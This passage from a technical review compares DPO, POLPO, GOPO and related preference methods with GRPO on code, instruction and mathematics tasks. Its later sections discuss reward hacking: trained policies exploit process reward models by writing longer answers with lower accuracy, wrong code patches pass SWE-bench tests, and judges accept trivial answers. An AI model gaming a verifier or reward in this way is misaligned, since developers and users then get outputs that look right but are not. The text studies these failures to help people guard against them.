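| Imitation | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| Imitation | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Imitation and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO led by nine or ten points on IFEval, whose 25 types of constraint also appeared in training. On IFBench, which has 58 types that the models had not practised, its leads were only 3.4 and 1.3 points, or about ten and four of the 300 prompts. The experiment shows that GRPO was better at teaching the practised constraints, but it does not establish whether GRPO also taught a more general skill.

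Before this training, the two models scored 72.8% and 81.1% on IFEval. If those figures use the same strict scoring as the table, the extra DPO made the second model slightly worse at following the constraints it was being trained on.

The main confound is the source of the answers. Pyatkin and colleagues built the pairs from the outputs of five other models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. GRPO sampled 16 answers per prompt from the policy itself, so training could correct the policy's own mistakes as they changed. The rewards may have differed too. For a prompt with several constraints, the team's GRPO reward adds up the separate check results, so an answer that meets four of five constraints can score higher than one that meets two. The pairs recorded only that one answer met every constraint and the other did not.

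DPO's β of 5, fifty times the 0.1 used in earlier examples, raises a further doubt. Under the standard loss, a pair's weight would fall to a tenth of its starting value once the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one had grown by a factor of 1.8. The updates might therefore have become too small long before the policy learned the constraint. However, some versions of DPO average log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, and a β of 5 is not unusual for those versions.

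Pairs were also hard to build because the five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of their answers. If each model answered every prompt once and their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 58% of prompts. If they all succeeded on the same easy prompts, the figure would be only 26%, the rate of the best single model. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most of the models succeeded and failed on the same prompts, so adding models brought few new chosen answers.

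The successes were also skewed toward prompts with fewer constraints. Of the prompts that the models got entirely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five, so a dataset built this way contains few examples of the combinations that models most need to practise. GRPO can train on those harder prompts without a perfect answer, as long as some of the policy's attempts meet more constraints than others.

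That advantage can't explain the results in the table, because both methods trained on the same 31,751 prompts, all of which had yielded a pair. GRPO's lead might have been larger if it had also trained on the prompts that yielded no pair.

### How much freshness could explain

Direct RL had its largest leads in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Pyatkin and colleagues. In all three, DPO learned at least partly from answers that the policy hadn't written. In mathematics, switching from offline to online DPO raised the score on the main test by about five points. An effect of that size would account for around half of GRPO's lead on IFEval. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the offline mathematics pairs came from the model's own earlier answers rather than from five unrelated models.

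When Zeng and colleagues kept the answers equally recent, using the tests directly did clearly better with only one of three starting models. That comparison was with a learned reward model, not with DPO, which has no separate reward model whose errors could mislead the policy. The evidence from code and instruction following therefore supports checking the policy's own recent answers much more strongly than it supports using GRPO's loss over DPO's.

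A team could run a controlled test of the two losses on long agent runs by collecting one set of runs from its own agent. It could then train one copy of the agent with DPO on pairs of passing and failing runs, and another with offline GRPO on the rewards for the same runs. Both copies would learn from equally old runs by the same agent, and the team would only have to collect the runs, the expensive part, once.

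## What if each answer faces several checks?

When an answer faces several checks, comparisons can keep information that a single reward discards. For example, a program may have to pass dozens of tests, or an instruction may set five constraints. Direct RL needs one number per answer, so the developer must combine the results into a score, while comparisons can use the separate results. Using them separately clearly helped on a small artificial task. The best comparison-based method also did better on real code and instructions, but the extra information was probably not the main reason.

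### Three programs and three tests

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, illustrate the problem with three programs:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | All-pass reward | Check score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Program B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Program C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

An all-pass reward gives 1 to an answer that passes every check and 0 to any other. All three programs here get 0, so GRPO has no training signal. If the reward is instead the share of checks passed, called the check score, A scores higher than B and C, and GRPO's advantages become +1.41 for A and −0.71 each for B and C. Training then penalizes B as much as C, although B is the only program that passes test 3, which any correct program must pass.

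Pareto dominance is more cautious. One answer dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. A dominates C, but neither can be compared with B, because each passes a check that B fails and fails a check that B passes.

No single score can represent this relation. If equal scores meant "no verdict", B would have to score the same as A and the same as C. A and C would then be equal too, even though one is clearly better than the other. A weighted score has to compare A and B, and it ranks B higher only if test 3 is worth more than tests 1 and 2 together. Dominance loses information too, since it doesn't record how many extra checks the better answer passed.

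Direct RL can also treat the checks separately. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compute a GRPO advantage for each reward, add these up, and rescale the totals across the batch. Suppose one answer passes two checks and another passes neither. Ordinary GRPO gives them +1 and −1, the same as if the better answer had passed only one. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives +2 and −2 when the better answer passes both checks, and +1 and −1 when it passes only one. But GDPO doesn't help program B, because each test splits the three programs two to one. All three tests therefore have the same standard deviation, and the separate advantages again add up to +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

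### A loss for incomplete rankings

Yamashita and colleagues turn the dominance relation into a loss called Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). Each answer gets the same kind of score as in DPO, s = β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer lists, converts these scores into a probability for every possible ranking. It picks the top answer with probability proportional to w = e<sup>s</sup>, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. For example,

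$$P(A,B,C)=\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C}$$

POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that agree with the dominance relation and trains the policy to raise the total. In the example, a ranking only has to put A before C, which leaves A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. Write W for the sum of the three weights. The two rankings that start with A have a combined probability of w<sub>A</sub>/W, because one of them must follow once A is on top. The third has probability w<sub>B</sub>/W × w<sub>A</sub>/(w<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>C</sub>). The total is

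$$\frac{w_A}{W}\left(1+\frac{w_B}{w_A+w_C}\right)=\frac{w_A}{W}\cdot\frac{W}{w_A+w_C}=\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_C}=\sigma(s_A-s_C)$$

The negative logarithm of this is the DPO loss for the pair A and C. Program B does not appear in the loss, so training on this pair does not directly raise or lower B's probability.

POLPO and DPO differ when there is more than one comparison. Suppose one answer dominates two others. At equal scores, Plackett–Luce gives it a one-in-three chance of coming first. Two separate DPO losses treat the comparisons as independent, which amounts to a chance of ½ × ½, or one in four. With a single pass/fail check, POLPO's first update still points in the same direction as GRPO's, apart from GRPO's division by length. The same is true of DPO's first update when it uses every pair.

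The calculation may have to consider every subset of the group, up to 256 for eight answers and 65,536 for sixteen. It added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments, but a group of 32 answers could have more than four billion subsets to consider.

### FizzBuzz

In the artificial task, a policy must write a version of FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. With the divisors 3 and 5, the program should return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. The policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor and one of the three words, and the program follows the first branch that applies. Each whole number from 1 to 60 is one check.

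With divisors up to 60 to choose from, there are about 5.5 million possible programs, of which two are correct. Even 512,000 programs, the whole training budget, would contain only 0.18 correct ones on average if the policy never improved. The table shows how many of five runs reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program within that budget:

| Possible programs | Divisors | GRPO, all-pass reward | GRPO, check score | POLPO, check-score ranks | POLPO, Pareto order |
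|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74,088 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 658,503 | 3 and 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5.5 million | 3 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5.5 million | 3 and 7 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5.5 million | 3 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

POLPO with the Pareto order succeeded in all 25 runs and needed only about 100,000 programs in the largest search space. The version with check-score ranks uses the same loss but succeeded in only 17 runs, almost the same as GRPO's 16 with the check score as reward, so the advantage on this task came from the Pareto order rather than the loss.

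The case of 3 and 11 shows why, because 33 is the only number up to 60 that is a multiple of both. A program that first looks for multiples of 3 and then for multiples of 11 can score 59 out of 60, missing only 33. A program that handles 33 and the other multiples of 11 correctly but lacks a branch for the other multiples of 3 scores only 41. Check-score training lowers the second program's probability relative to the first's, although the second contains the branch for 33 that a correct program needs. Under Pareto dominance, only another program that passes 33 can beat the second program. After 153,600 programs, GRPO's policy had an average check score of 98.07% but only a 0.03% chance of passing 33, compared with 99.28% for POLPO's.

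### Code and instructions with fresh answers

Yamashita and colleagues also trained language models, giving every method fresh answers from its own policy. The earlier evidence on code and instructions lacked this comparison. The table shows how often a model's single answer passed every check. Brackets give the standard deviation over three training runs, except for APPS, which had only one run.

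| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS, 1.5B model | IFM5, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 62.4% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.5% (1.0) | 66.5% (0.3) | 23.6% | 56.4% (0.8) |
| GRPO, check score | 42.5% (0.6) | 66.6% (0.5) | 23.3% | 57.1% (1.7) |
| GDPO | 36.5% (1.4) | 66.6% (0.5) | 23.4% | 56.8% (0.3) |
| GRPO, Pareto advantages | 40.5% (0.4) | 66.2% (0.4) | – | – |
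| DPO on Pareto pairs | 39.7% (2.3) | 66.3% (0.8) | 21.7% | 61.0% (0.6) |
| POLPO, check-score ranks | 42.0% (1.9) | 67.4% (2.1) | – | – |
| POLPO, Pareto order | 44.7% (0.6) | 67.9% (0.8) | 25.9% | 61.3% (0.2) |

MBPP consists of short Python problems with three tests each. The APPS column covers the introductory problems in that collection. IFM5 is an instruction dataset drawn from the training data that Pyatkin and colleagues released, and each prompt has up to five constraints.

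POLPO has the highest score in every column, but its leads are mostly small. On APPS, it beat the best direct RL method, a REINFORCE variant not shown in the table, by 16 problems out of 1,000. On MBPP with the larger model, POLPO's average check score was 4.3 points higher than check-score GRPO's, but its share of fully solved problems was only 1.3 points higher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AceCode, a set of coding questions from Zeng and colleagues, POLPO tied with all-pass GRPO on one outside test and led by 1.3 to 1.9 points on three others, again in a single run.

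Plain DPO on Pareto pairs did worse than GRPO on code. On MBPP it trailed by 2.7 points with the smaller model, whose DPO runs varied a lot, and by 0.3 points with the larger one. On IFM5, however, DPO beat check-score GRPO by 3.9 points. When Pyatkin and colleagues tested practised constraints, offline DPO had lost to GRPO by nine or ten points. Fresher answers are a likely reason for the reversal, since DPO's pairs now came from 16 answers per prompt by the current policy. But the starting model, the value of β and the way of forming pairs also differed, and freshness can't explain why DPO trailed on code, where its answers were just as fresh.

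The Pareto relation accounts for only part of DPO's lead on IFM5. On prompts with a single constraint, where dominance reduces to pass/fail, DPO still led all-pass GRPO by 1.7 points. Its lead over check-score GRPO reached 5.8 points on prompts with four constraints, where the relation can differ more from pass/fail. Tuning may also have mattered, because every method used the same learning rate on IFM5, whereas the team chose the rate by validation for the main coding methods.

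### Where POLPO's lead came from

A Pareto order gives the same ranking as the check score when the answers' passed checks are nested, for example when one program passes test 1, another passes tests 1 and 2, and a third passes all three. Yamashita and colleagues counted the groups that had both at least one dominating answer and some answers that dominance couldn't compare. Such groups made up at most about 7% of all MBPP groups for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one. On IFM5, their share fell from 8.9% at the start of training to 1.4% at the end.

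The team compared POLPO's Pareto order with check-score ranks only on MBPP, where the two rarely differ, so the larger model's gap of 0.5 points in problems solved is unsurprising. The gap of 3.6 points in its average check score is more puzzling, because it is large for a change that affected so few groups. APPS and AceCode would have been better tests, because the two orders conflicted in 14% to 23% of their groups.

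GRPO with Pareto advantages did no better than ordinary GRPO. The team concludes that POLPO's gains need both the Pareto relation and its likelihood, but this ablation can't support the claim about the likelihood. POLPO used β = 0.001, so even if training changed an answer's log-ratio by 100, its score would move by only 0.1. POLPO's weights therefore probably stayed close to the values they take when scores are equal, which are the values the GRPO version used as advantages.

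Two other differences between the versions could each explain the gap. Unlike POLPO, the GRPO version divided each answer's contribution by its length. It also used the learning rate from ordinary GRPO, which was 2.5 times lower than POLPO's on the small model and five times lower on the large one.

### Better scores instead of comparisons

Developers using direct RL can respond by improving the score. The plain check score had brought one 7-billion-parameter model little lasting benefit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* found that it did no better with two other starting models or a second RL algorithm. With Qwen3-4B, it lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 points.

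To find out why, the study took 392 problems for which none of the policy's 16 programs passed every test. One small update on the check scores barely changed the probability of a known correct program. DeepSeek-R1, as judge, sorted the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those that took the wrong approach. In 57% of the groups, the update made some program with the wrong approach more likely and one that was nearly right less likely. With other judging instructions and a second judge, this figure was between 22% and 42%. In one group, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it scored higher than a program that used a better method but had a bug.

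Pareto dominance wouldn't always prevent this mistake. If the bug makes the better program fail every test, any program that passes one test dominates it. Dominance protects the better program only if that program passes a test that the other one fails.

Easy tests can also far outnumber hard ones. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model on TACO, a collection of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one. The paper's reward gives more weight to tests that few programs pass and less to clusters of tests with similar difficulty. It also adds a separate reward for passing every test. The paper reports gains of up to 8.83 points over other rewards.

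*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward* had found no benefit from weighting tests by difficulty, but it estimated difficulty only once, using other models, and had no separate reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues' proposed reward would have been a strong rival on FizzBuzz because it would give extra weight to input 33, which answers rarely passed. GRPO's failure there shows a weakness of counting all checks equally, not of scores in general.

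GDPO was built for different kinds of rewards, such as correctness and format. Across five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 32.8% accuracy on a tool-calling test, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. With two rewards for code, its average share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four collections of problems. When a third reward penalised crashes, that advantage nearly disappeared, although GDPO's programs still crashed less often.

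Normalising checks separately can also give a minor check too much weight. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and one of the right answers is the only one of the eight to miss a required format. That answer gets +1 for correctness and −2.65 for format, a total of −1.65. The wrong answers get −1 and +0.38, a total of −0.62. GDPO therefore pushes the right answer down harder than the wrong ones, while a simple sum of the two rewards would score them equally.

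One remedy is to give the format reward only when the answer is right. The right answer without the format then gets about +0.23 and the wrong ones −1.77. When Liu and colleagues did this with a reward for short answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 57.7% of AIME problems instead of 53.1%, but the share of its answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' training logs, also recommends making minor rewards depend on correctness. None of its four GDPO variants beat a single reward of this kind, but one was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs provide little evidence about GDPO itself.

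The Pareto order cannot give correctness priority either, because it does not rank a right answer that breaks a formatting rule against a wrong answer that obeys it. Yamashita and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with added constraints, such as avoiding commas. With its separate reasoning stage switched off, the POLPO model met all constraints on 81.4% of problems, compared with 55.7% for all-pass GRPO, but solved only 26.9% correctly, compared with 31.4%. It did both on 21.4%, about five more of the 420 problems than the GRPO model. A developer who cares most about correct mathematics would prefer the GRPO model. To reflect that priority, a ranking must compare correctness first and use the other checks only to break ties.

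### When no answer dominates another

A group in which no answer dominates another teaches POLPO nothing, even if the answers pass very different checks. Such groups were rare in these experiments, at most about 1% on code and 1.3% on instructions. The risk grows with the number of unrelated checks. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of passing each of K checks, the chance that one of two answers dominates the other is

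$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^K-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K\right]$$

That is 59% for three checks, 11% for ten and 0.6% for twenty. FizzBuzz had 60 checks, but a single branch decides many of them at once, so dominance was still common enough to learn from. Larger models might also behave differently, since no model trained with POLPO had more than 4 billion parameters.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, combine the signals from direct RL and preference pairs. They start from a direct RL method that ignores any answer with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. In their tool-calling data, about a quarter of the ignored answers matched the reference tool calls exactly. Whether the method ignored an answer also depended on the other answers in its group, whereas a dominance comparison depends only on the two answers being compared. When they enlarged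 the group from 4 answers to 64, the method's decision changed for 16% of answers with two rewards and 27% with three.

Nearly nine in ten of the ignored answers either dominated another answer in their group or were dominated by one. GPDPO uses those comparisons in a DPO-style loss and keeps direct RL for the remaining answers. It outperformed GRPO and GDPO on API-Bank, a tool-calling test, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Because GPDPO combines preference pairs with direct RL, the result doesn't show that pairs could replace direct RL.

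## Do ranks make training steadier or more robust to noisy scores?

Ranks can remove some unusually large updates, but they make the average update noisier. No experiment has yet directly tested whether they are more robust to noisy scores. Their best result in mathematics comes from a method that ranks answers first by correctness and then by a second score, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from ranking.

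A ranking covers a whole group of answers, as GRPO's advantages do, but it contains only ordinal information, as preference pairs do.

### What ranking does to a score

Any change to the scores that keeps the answers in the same order leaves their ranks unchanged. GRPO is already unaffected by the simplest of these changes, such as multiplying every score by ten. Ranks are also unaffected by uneven stretching, such as when a reward model exaggerates the differences between good answers.

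Ranks also limit the effect of outliers. Suppose seven answers score 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.6, and an eighth scores 10. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.64 and the other seven between −0.48 and −0.27, so it pushes all seven down, with little difference between them. With evenly spaced ranks from +2 to −2, the eighth gets +2 and the others run from +1.43 down to −2.

The drawback is that ranks magnify trivial differences. If four answers score almost exactly 0.9 and four almost exactly 0.1, GRPO gives the good ones about +1 each. Ranks give them +2, +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29. If the tiny differences among the good answers are only noise, the first still gets seven times the push of the fourth.

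Noise also reverses small differences most easily. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge that adds a random, normally distributed error to each true score. If the errors are as large as the spread of true scores in a group of eight, an answer one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the wrong sign about 14% of the time, and an answer a quarter of a standard deviation away does about 39% of the time. GRPO usually gives answers near the mean small advantages, so these mistakes have little effect. With ranks, when two neighbouring answers swap places, each answer's advantage changes by 0.57, however close their true quality.

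Whether ranks help therefore depends on the kind of noise. They limit the damage from a rare, wildly wrong score, but they can amplify many small errors. They also preserve any mistake in the order within a group, and *GRRM* (2026), which develops reward models for translation, warns that any such mistake misleads GRPO.

### GOPO and learned reward models

The case for ranks is strongest when the score comes from a learned reward model. Such models usually learn from comparisons, so they should be better at telling which answer is better than at telling by how much. For this reason, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. An answer with rank ρ among G answers, where 1 is the best, gets

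$$A=2-\frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1}$$

The comparison of GOPO with GRPO used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on summarisation and chat with eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared the two methods' answers after equal numbers of training steps. GOPO won most of these comparisons, with a win rate of about 60% at best. At the end of training, its win rate averaged 54.4% across the three models, two tasks and three sampling temperatures. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

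The team also trained on instruction following with a reward model and tested the resulting models on IFEval, where a program checks the answers. GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's at every temperature tested.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that ranks are robust to noise, because Choi and colleagues never varied how noisy the scores were. GOPO's advantages are also larger on average than GRPO's, and its policy moved away from the reference model faster. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty might have learned just as quickly. Some optimisers, such as Adam, largely cancel a change in the overall size of the gradients, but larger advantages would still carry more weight relative to a fixed KL penalty.

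### Ranking pass/fail results

A pass/fail reward has only one possible gap, so there are no unreliable gap sizes for ranking to remove. Most answers also tie. If tied answers share their average rank, a group with m correct and n wrong answers gets

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{2n}{G-1},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac{2m}{G-1}$$

For a group of G answers, m correct and n incorrect, GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of n/G and each incorrect answer −m/G. The ranked version multiplies both by the same constant, so ranking answers by correctness alone just rescales an existing direct RL method.

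Breaking ties at random would be worse because it adds pure noise. In a group of eight correct answers, GRPO's advantages are all zero, whereas ranks with randomly broken ties would run from +2 to −2 and push down the probability of four correct answers.

*G3PO* breaks the ties with a process reward model, which scores the reasoning as well as the result. Correctness always comes first, and the process score only orders answers with the same verdict. This gives correctness the priority that Pareto dominance could not express. The table compares the advantages in groups of eight:

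| Group | GRPO on correctness | Ranks of correctness, ties shared | Correctness first, then process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | +1.73 each | +1.71 each | +2.00, +1.43 |
| Six wrong answers | −0.58 each | −0.57 each | +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43, −2.00 |
| One correct answer | +2.65 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Seven wrong answers | −0.38 each | −0.29 each | +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43, −2.00 |

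Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, but some wrong answers now have positive advantages. When only one of eight answers is correct, the three best-scored wrong answers get a combined +2.57, more than the correct answer's +2. On easy problems, where seven of eight answers are correct, three of the correct ones get negative advantages. With a pass/fail reward, GRPO never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage or a correct answer a negative one.

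### Results in mathematics

Despite this side effect, the method did well. The experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained it for one pass through the MATH problems, and tested it on seven sets of problems with 32 attempts at each. The starting model averaged 28.0%. The trained models averaged:

| Signal | GRPO's advantages | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 37.4% | 36.0% |
| Process score | 36.4% | 37.1% |
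| Both | 39.5% (best weighted sum) | 42.1% (correctness first) |

With a single signal, ranks made little difference. They did 1.4 points worse than GRPO when the signal was correctness and 0.7 points better when it was the process score. These results fit the idea that ranks suit learned scores better than exact ones, but each figure comes from one training run. The tie-breaking method may also have hurt the run that ranked correctness alone, because GOPO's formula gives every answer a different rank.

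The combined method led on all seven tests, beating GRPO on correctness by 2.3 to 7.8 points, so luck in the tests is unlikely to explain its lead. It could still be due to luck in training, because all seven results come from one trained model.

*G3PO* attributes the gain to the strict priority of correctness, but the weighted sums cast doubt on this. The best weighted sum gave correctness 80% of the weight. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, a correct answer then scores at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so this sum orders answers exactly as the combined ranking does. An equally weighted sum also gives that order, apart from possible ties at the extremes, yet it averaged only 37.5%. The three runs therefore ordered answers in essentially the same way, but their results differed by up to 4.6 points. Unless chance differences between single runs explain the gap, the spacing between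 the answers' scores must have mattered.

The runs that used GOPO's formula on one signal also had large advantages but scored no better than GRPO, so larger advantages are not an obvious explanation. The even spacing may suit this mixture of signals. To find out, a team would need to repeat the combined ranking and the 80% weighted sum with several random seeds.

The GRPO baseline also looks weak. It reached 64.3% on MATH-500, and the combined ranking reached 70.3%, whereas Xiong and colleagues' GRPO run had taken the same starting model to 81.3%. The training problems and test settings differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the combined method's advantage might shrink against a stronger direct RL run.

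In medicine, the combined method averaged 65.2% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 62.7% for GRPO. Ranking by the process score alone failed there, producing outputs that the graders could not parse. The combined method needs a process reward model suited to the task, and in mathematics that model was as large as the policy. The method also relies completely on the verifier, so a wrong verdict puts an answer in the wrong part of the ranking.

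### Are the updates steadier?

Choi and colleagues derive how the choice of advantages affects the noise in an update. Let ξ be the random part of the update from one prompt, and let σ² measure how much the answers' score vectors vary. If those variations are uncorrelated between answers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\xi\|^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2$$

Noise therefore grows with the mean squared advantage. For untied ranks, that mean is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), or 1.71 with eight answers. For GRPO with eight answers, it is 0.875 if the standard deviation divides by G − 1, as *G3PO* assumes, or 1 if it divides by G, as in the examples here. Both values are below 1.71, so ranks add noise on average.

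The amount depends on the arbitrary choice of ±2 as the endpoints. Ranks from about −1.43 to +1.43 would have a mean square of 0.875. Ties also reduce the noise. If one answer in eight is correct and the seven wrong ones share a rank, the mean square is only 0.57.

Ranks do remove the very large advantage that GRPO gives to a lone correct answer. In a group of eight, that advantage is 2.47 or 2.65, depending on which standard deviation is used, and in a group of sixteen it rises to 3.75 or 3.87. Ranks never give more than 2. In small groups, however, ranks give the larger advantage. With two answers, they give ±2, while GRPO gives at most ±1.

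The measured gradients fit this mixed picture. The median gradient size was somewhat larger with the combined ranking (0.27) than with GRPO (0.22). But the combined ranking's gradient never exceeded twice its median size, while GRPO's did so on 7% of steps and peaked at almost five times its median.

The cap on a lone correct answer can hardly explain that difference by itself, because with eight answers it lowers the largest advantage by only about a fifth to a quarter. More likely, the difference arises because GRPO gets no training signal from groups with identical rewards, so the number of useful groups varies from step to step. The combined ranking gets a signal from nearly every group, since process scores rarely tie. That steadiness would come from the process scores, and GRPO could gain some of it by using them too.

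The practical benefit is also uncertain. These measurements were taken before gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size, so the spikes may have had little effect on the model. By the end of training, the policy had moved slightly less far from the reference model with the combined ranking (a KL divergence of 0.016) than with GRPO (0.018), but it had moved farther with ranks of the process score alone (0.024).

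### Training for longer

A policy can learn to get higher scores from a process reward model without reasoning better. To test how harmful this would be, *G3PO* trained for three times as long on MATH and compared the combined ranking with GRPO using an equally weighted sum of correctness and process score as the reward.

Both policies exploited the process score. Under GRPO, the average process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Under the combined ranking, the process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. Answers became 2.4 times as long under GRPO and 1.9 times as long under the ranking.

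The paper's explanation is that the process score can never lift a wrong answer above a correct one. But the equally weighted sum also prevents this almost completely. Ranks may have helped in another way, by limiting how much a policy can gain from an extreme score. With ranks, an answer gets the same advantage whether it beats the next one by a wide or a narrow margin, whereas in GRPO a wider margin usually gives a larger advantage. The two falls in accuracy differ by only 1.1 points, based on one run of each method, so the explanation needs more evidence.

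Neither method could prevent the exploitation, because both update on the process score alone when every answer in a group has the same verdict. Such groups become more common as the policy improves.

### Noisy scores for individual steps

Process reward models need training, and a verifier that checks only final answers can't score individual steps directly. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of each step by search. A policy generates several candidates for the next step, the search continues from them until it reaches full solutions, and each solution gets +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if not. A step's value reflects how often the solutions that pass through it succeed.

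These values are imprecise because each rests on few solutions. The team normally ran 16 attempts per problem. Even if all 16 passed independently through one step and half succeeded, the standard error of that step's average result would be 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The search considers eight candidates at each step, so most steps receive far fewer than 16 visits. The values can separate promising steps from hopeless ones, but they can't reliably rank several good steps.

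Guan and colleagues therefore used the values only to choose pairs. At each point in a solution, they took the two steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest. The high-value steps also had to lead to a correct final answer and the low-value steps to a wrong one. This gave four pairs per point, and they trained a preference model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

For comparison, they trained a second model with the same architecture to predict the values themselves. A third model learned from pairs of whole solutions. All three then guided the same policy:

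| What the model scores | Training signal | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | pairs | 82.6% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 64.2% |
| Steps | search values | 88.2% | 46.7% | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| Steps | pairs | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 75.2% |

The model trained on pairs of steps scored higher than the one trained on search values on every test, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The largest gap, on AIME, is a single problem out of 30. Scoring steps instead of whole solutions made a much bigger difference, but the whole-solution model only picked the best of several finished answers, while the other two guided a search.

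The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using pairs, because the preference model also trained on a different selection of steps. Its pairs left out the doubtful steps in the middle and used the final verdict as an extra filter, while the other model predicted a value for every step. Training that second model only on the clearest steps would show whether the gain came from the comparisons or the filtering.

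Comparisons may be useful even when the scores contain no noise. *MASPRM* (2025), which trains a similar model for teams of AI agents, points out that a search only needs to rank the next steps. A model that predicts exact values also has to learn how hard each problem is, which is irrelevant to choosing between two steps for the same problem.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this advantage mathematically, assuming that each score is the sum of a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting two scores for the same prompt removes the second part, however complicated it is, but discards information that comparisons between prompts could provide. In a simulation where answers to the same prompt rarely differed in the one feature that mattered, predicting the scores directly led to better choices. Adding a large enough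 prompt-dependent part to the scores reversed the result.

They also tested the idea on real language-model answers scored by three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, learning from differences between scores led to better choices than learning from the scores. With 512 answers, the average shortfall from the best available answer was 10% to 24% smaller. This method kept the size of each difference, so the gain came from comparing answers within a prompt, not from converting scores to ranks. GRPO makes a similar correction when it subtracts the group's mean score.

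Lee and colleagues also ran a small experiment modelled on rStar-Math, training simple scoring models on either search values or the preferences derived from them. With one type of model, training on preferences led to 16 of 100 competition problems being solved, compared with 15 for values. With another type, the results were 13 and 10. Each result comes from a single search run, so these small differences are weak evidence of which signal is better.

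## Do preferences resist reward hacking better?

Turning verdicts into preferences does not make them harder to hack, because a wrong verdict produces a wrong pair. Collecting the pairs before training does help, because the policy can't search for new flaws in the verifier while it trains, and people can inspect and filter the data first. Both benefits come from fixed data, so online DPO loses them, while direct RL on stored answers would share them. No published experiment seems to have compared hacking under the two methods with the same flawed verifier. The evidence therefore comes from how the methods work and from experiments that tested only one of them.

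### Where verifiers go wrong

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false pass). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly make false rejections. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers. Tests for code more often produce false passes. On 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Some language models used as judges accept an answer that consists of a single colon.

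*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures how often flawed verifiers prefer the worse of two texts, and therefore how often they would produce wrong preference pairs. With 5%, 15% and 30% noise added to the step that extracts information from a text, the verifier chose wrongly in 4.3%, 14.3% and 30.8% of cases. A verifier that checked only the outcome, when the true reward also depended on the process, chose wrongly 50.4% of the time.

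### How one false pass enters each route

Take the earlier group of eight answers, two of them correct, and suppose the verifier also accepts one of the six wrong ones. GRPO's advantages change as follows:

| Answers | All verdicts right | One false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | +1.73 each | +1.29 each |
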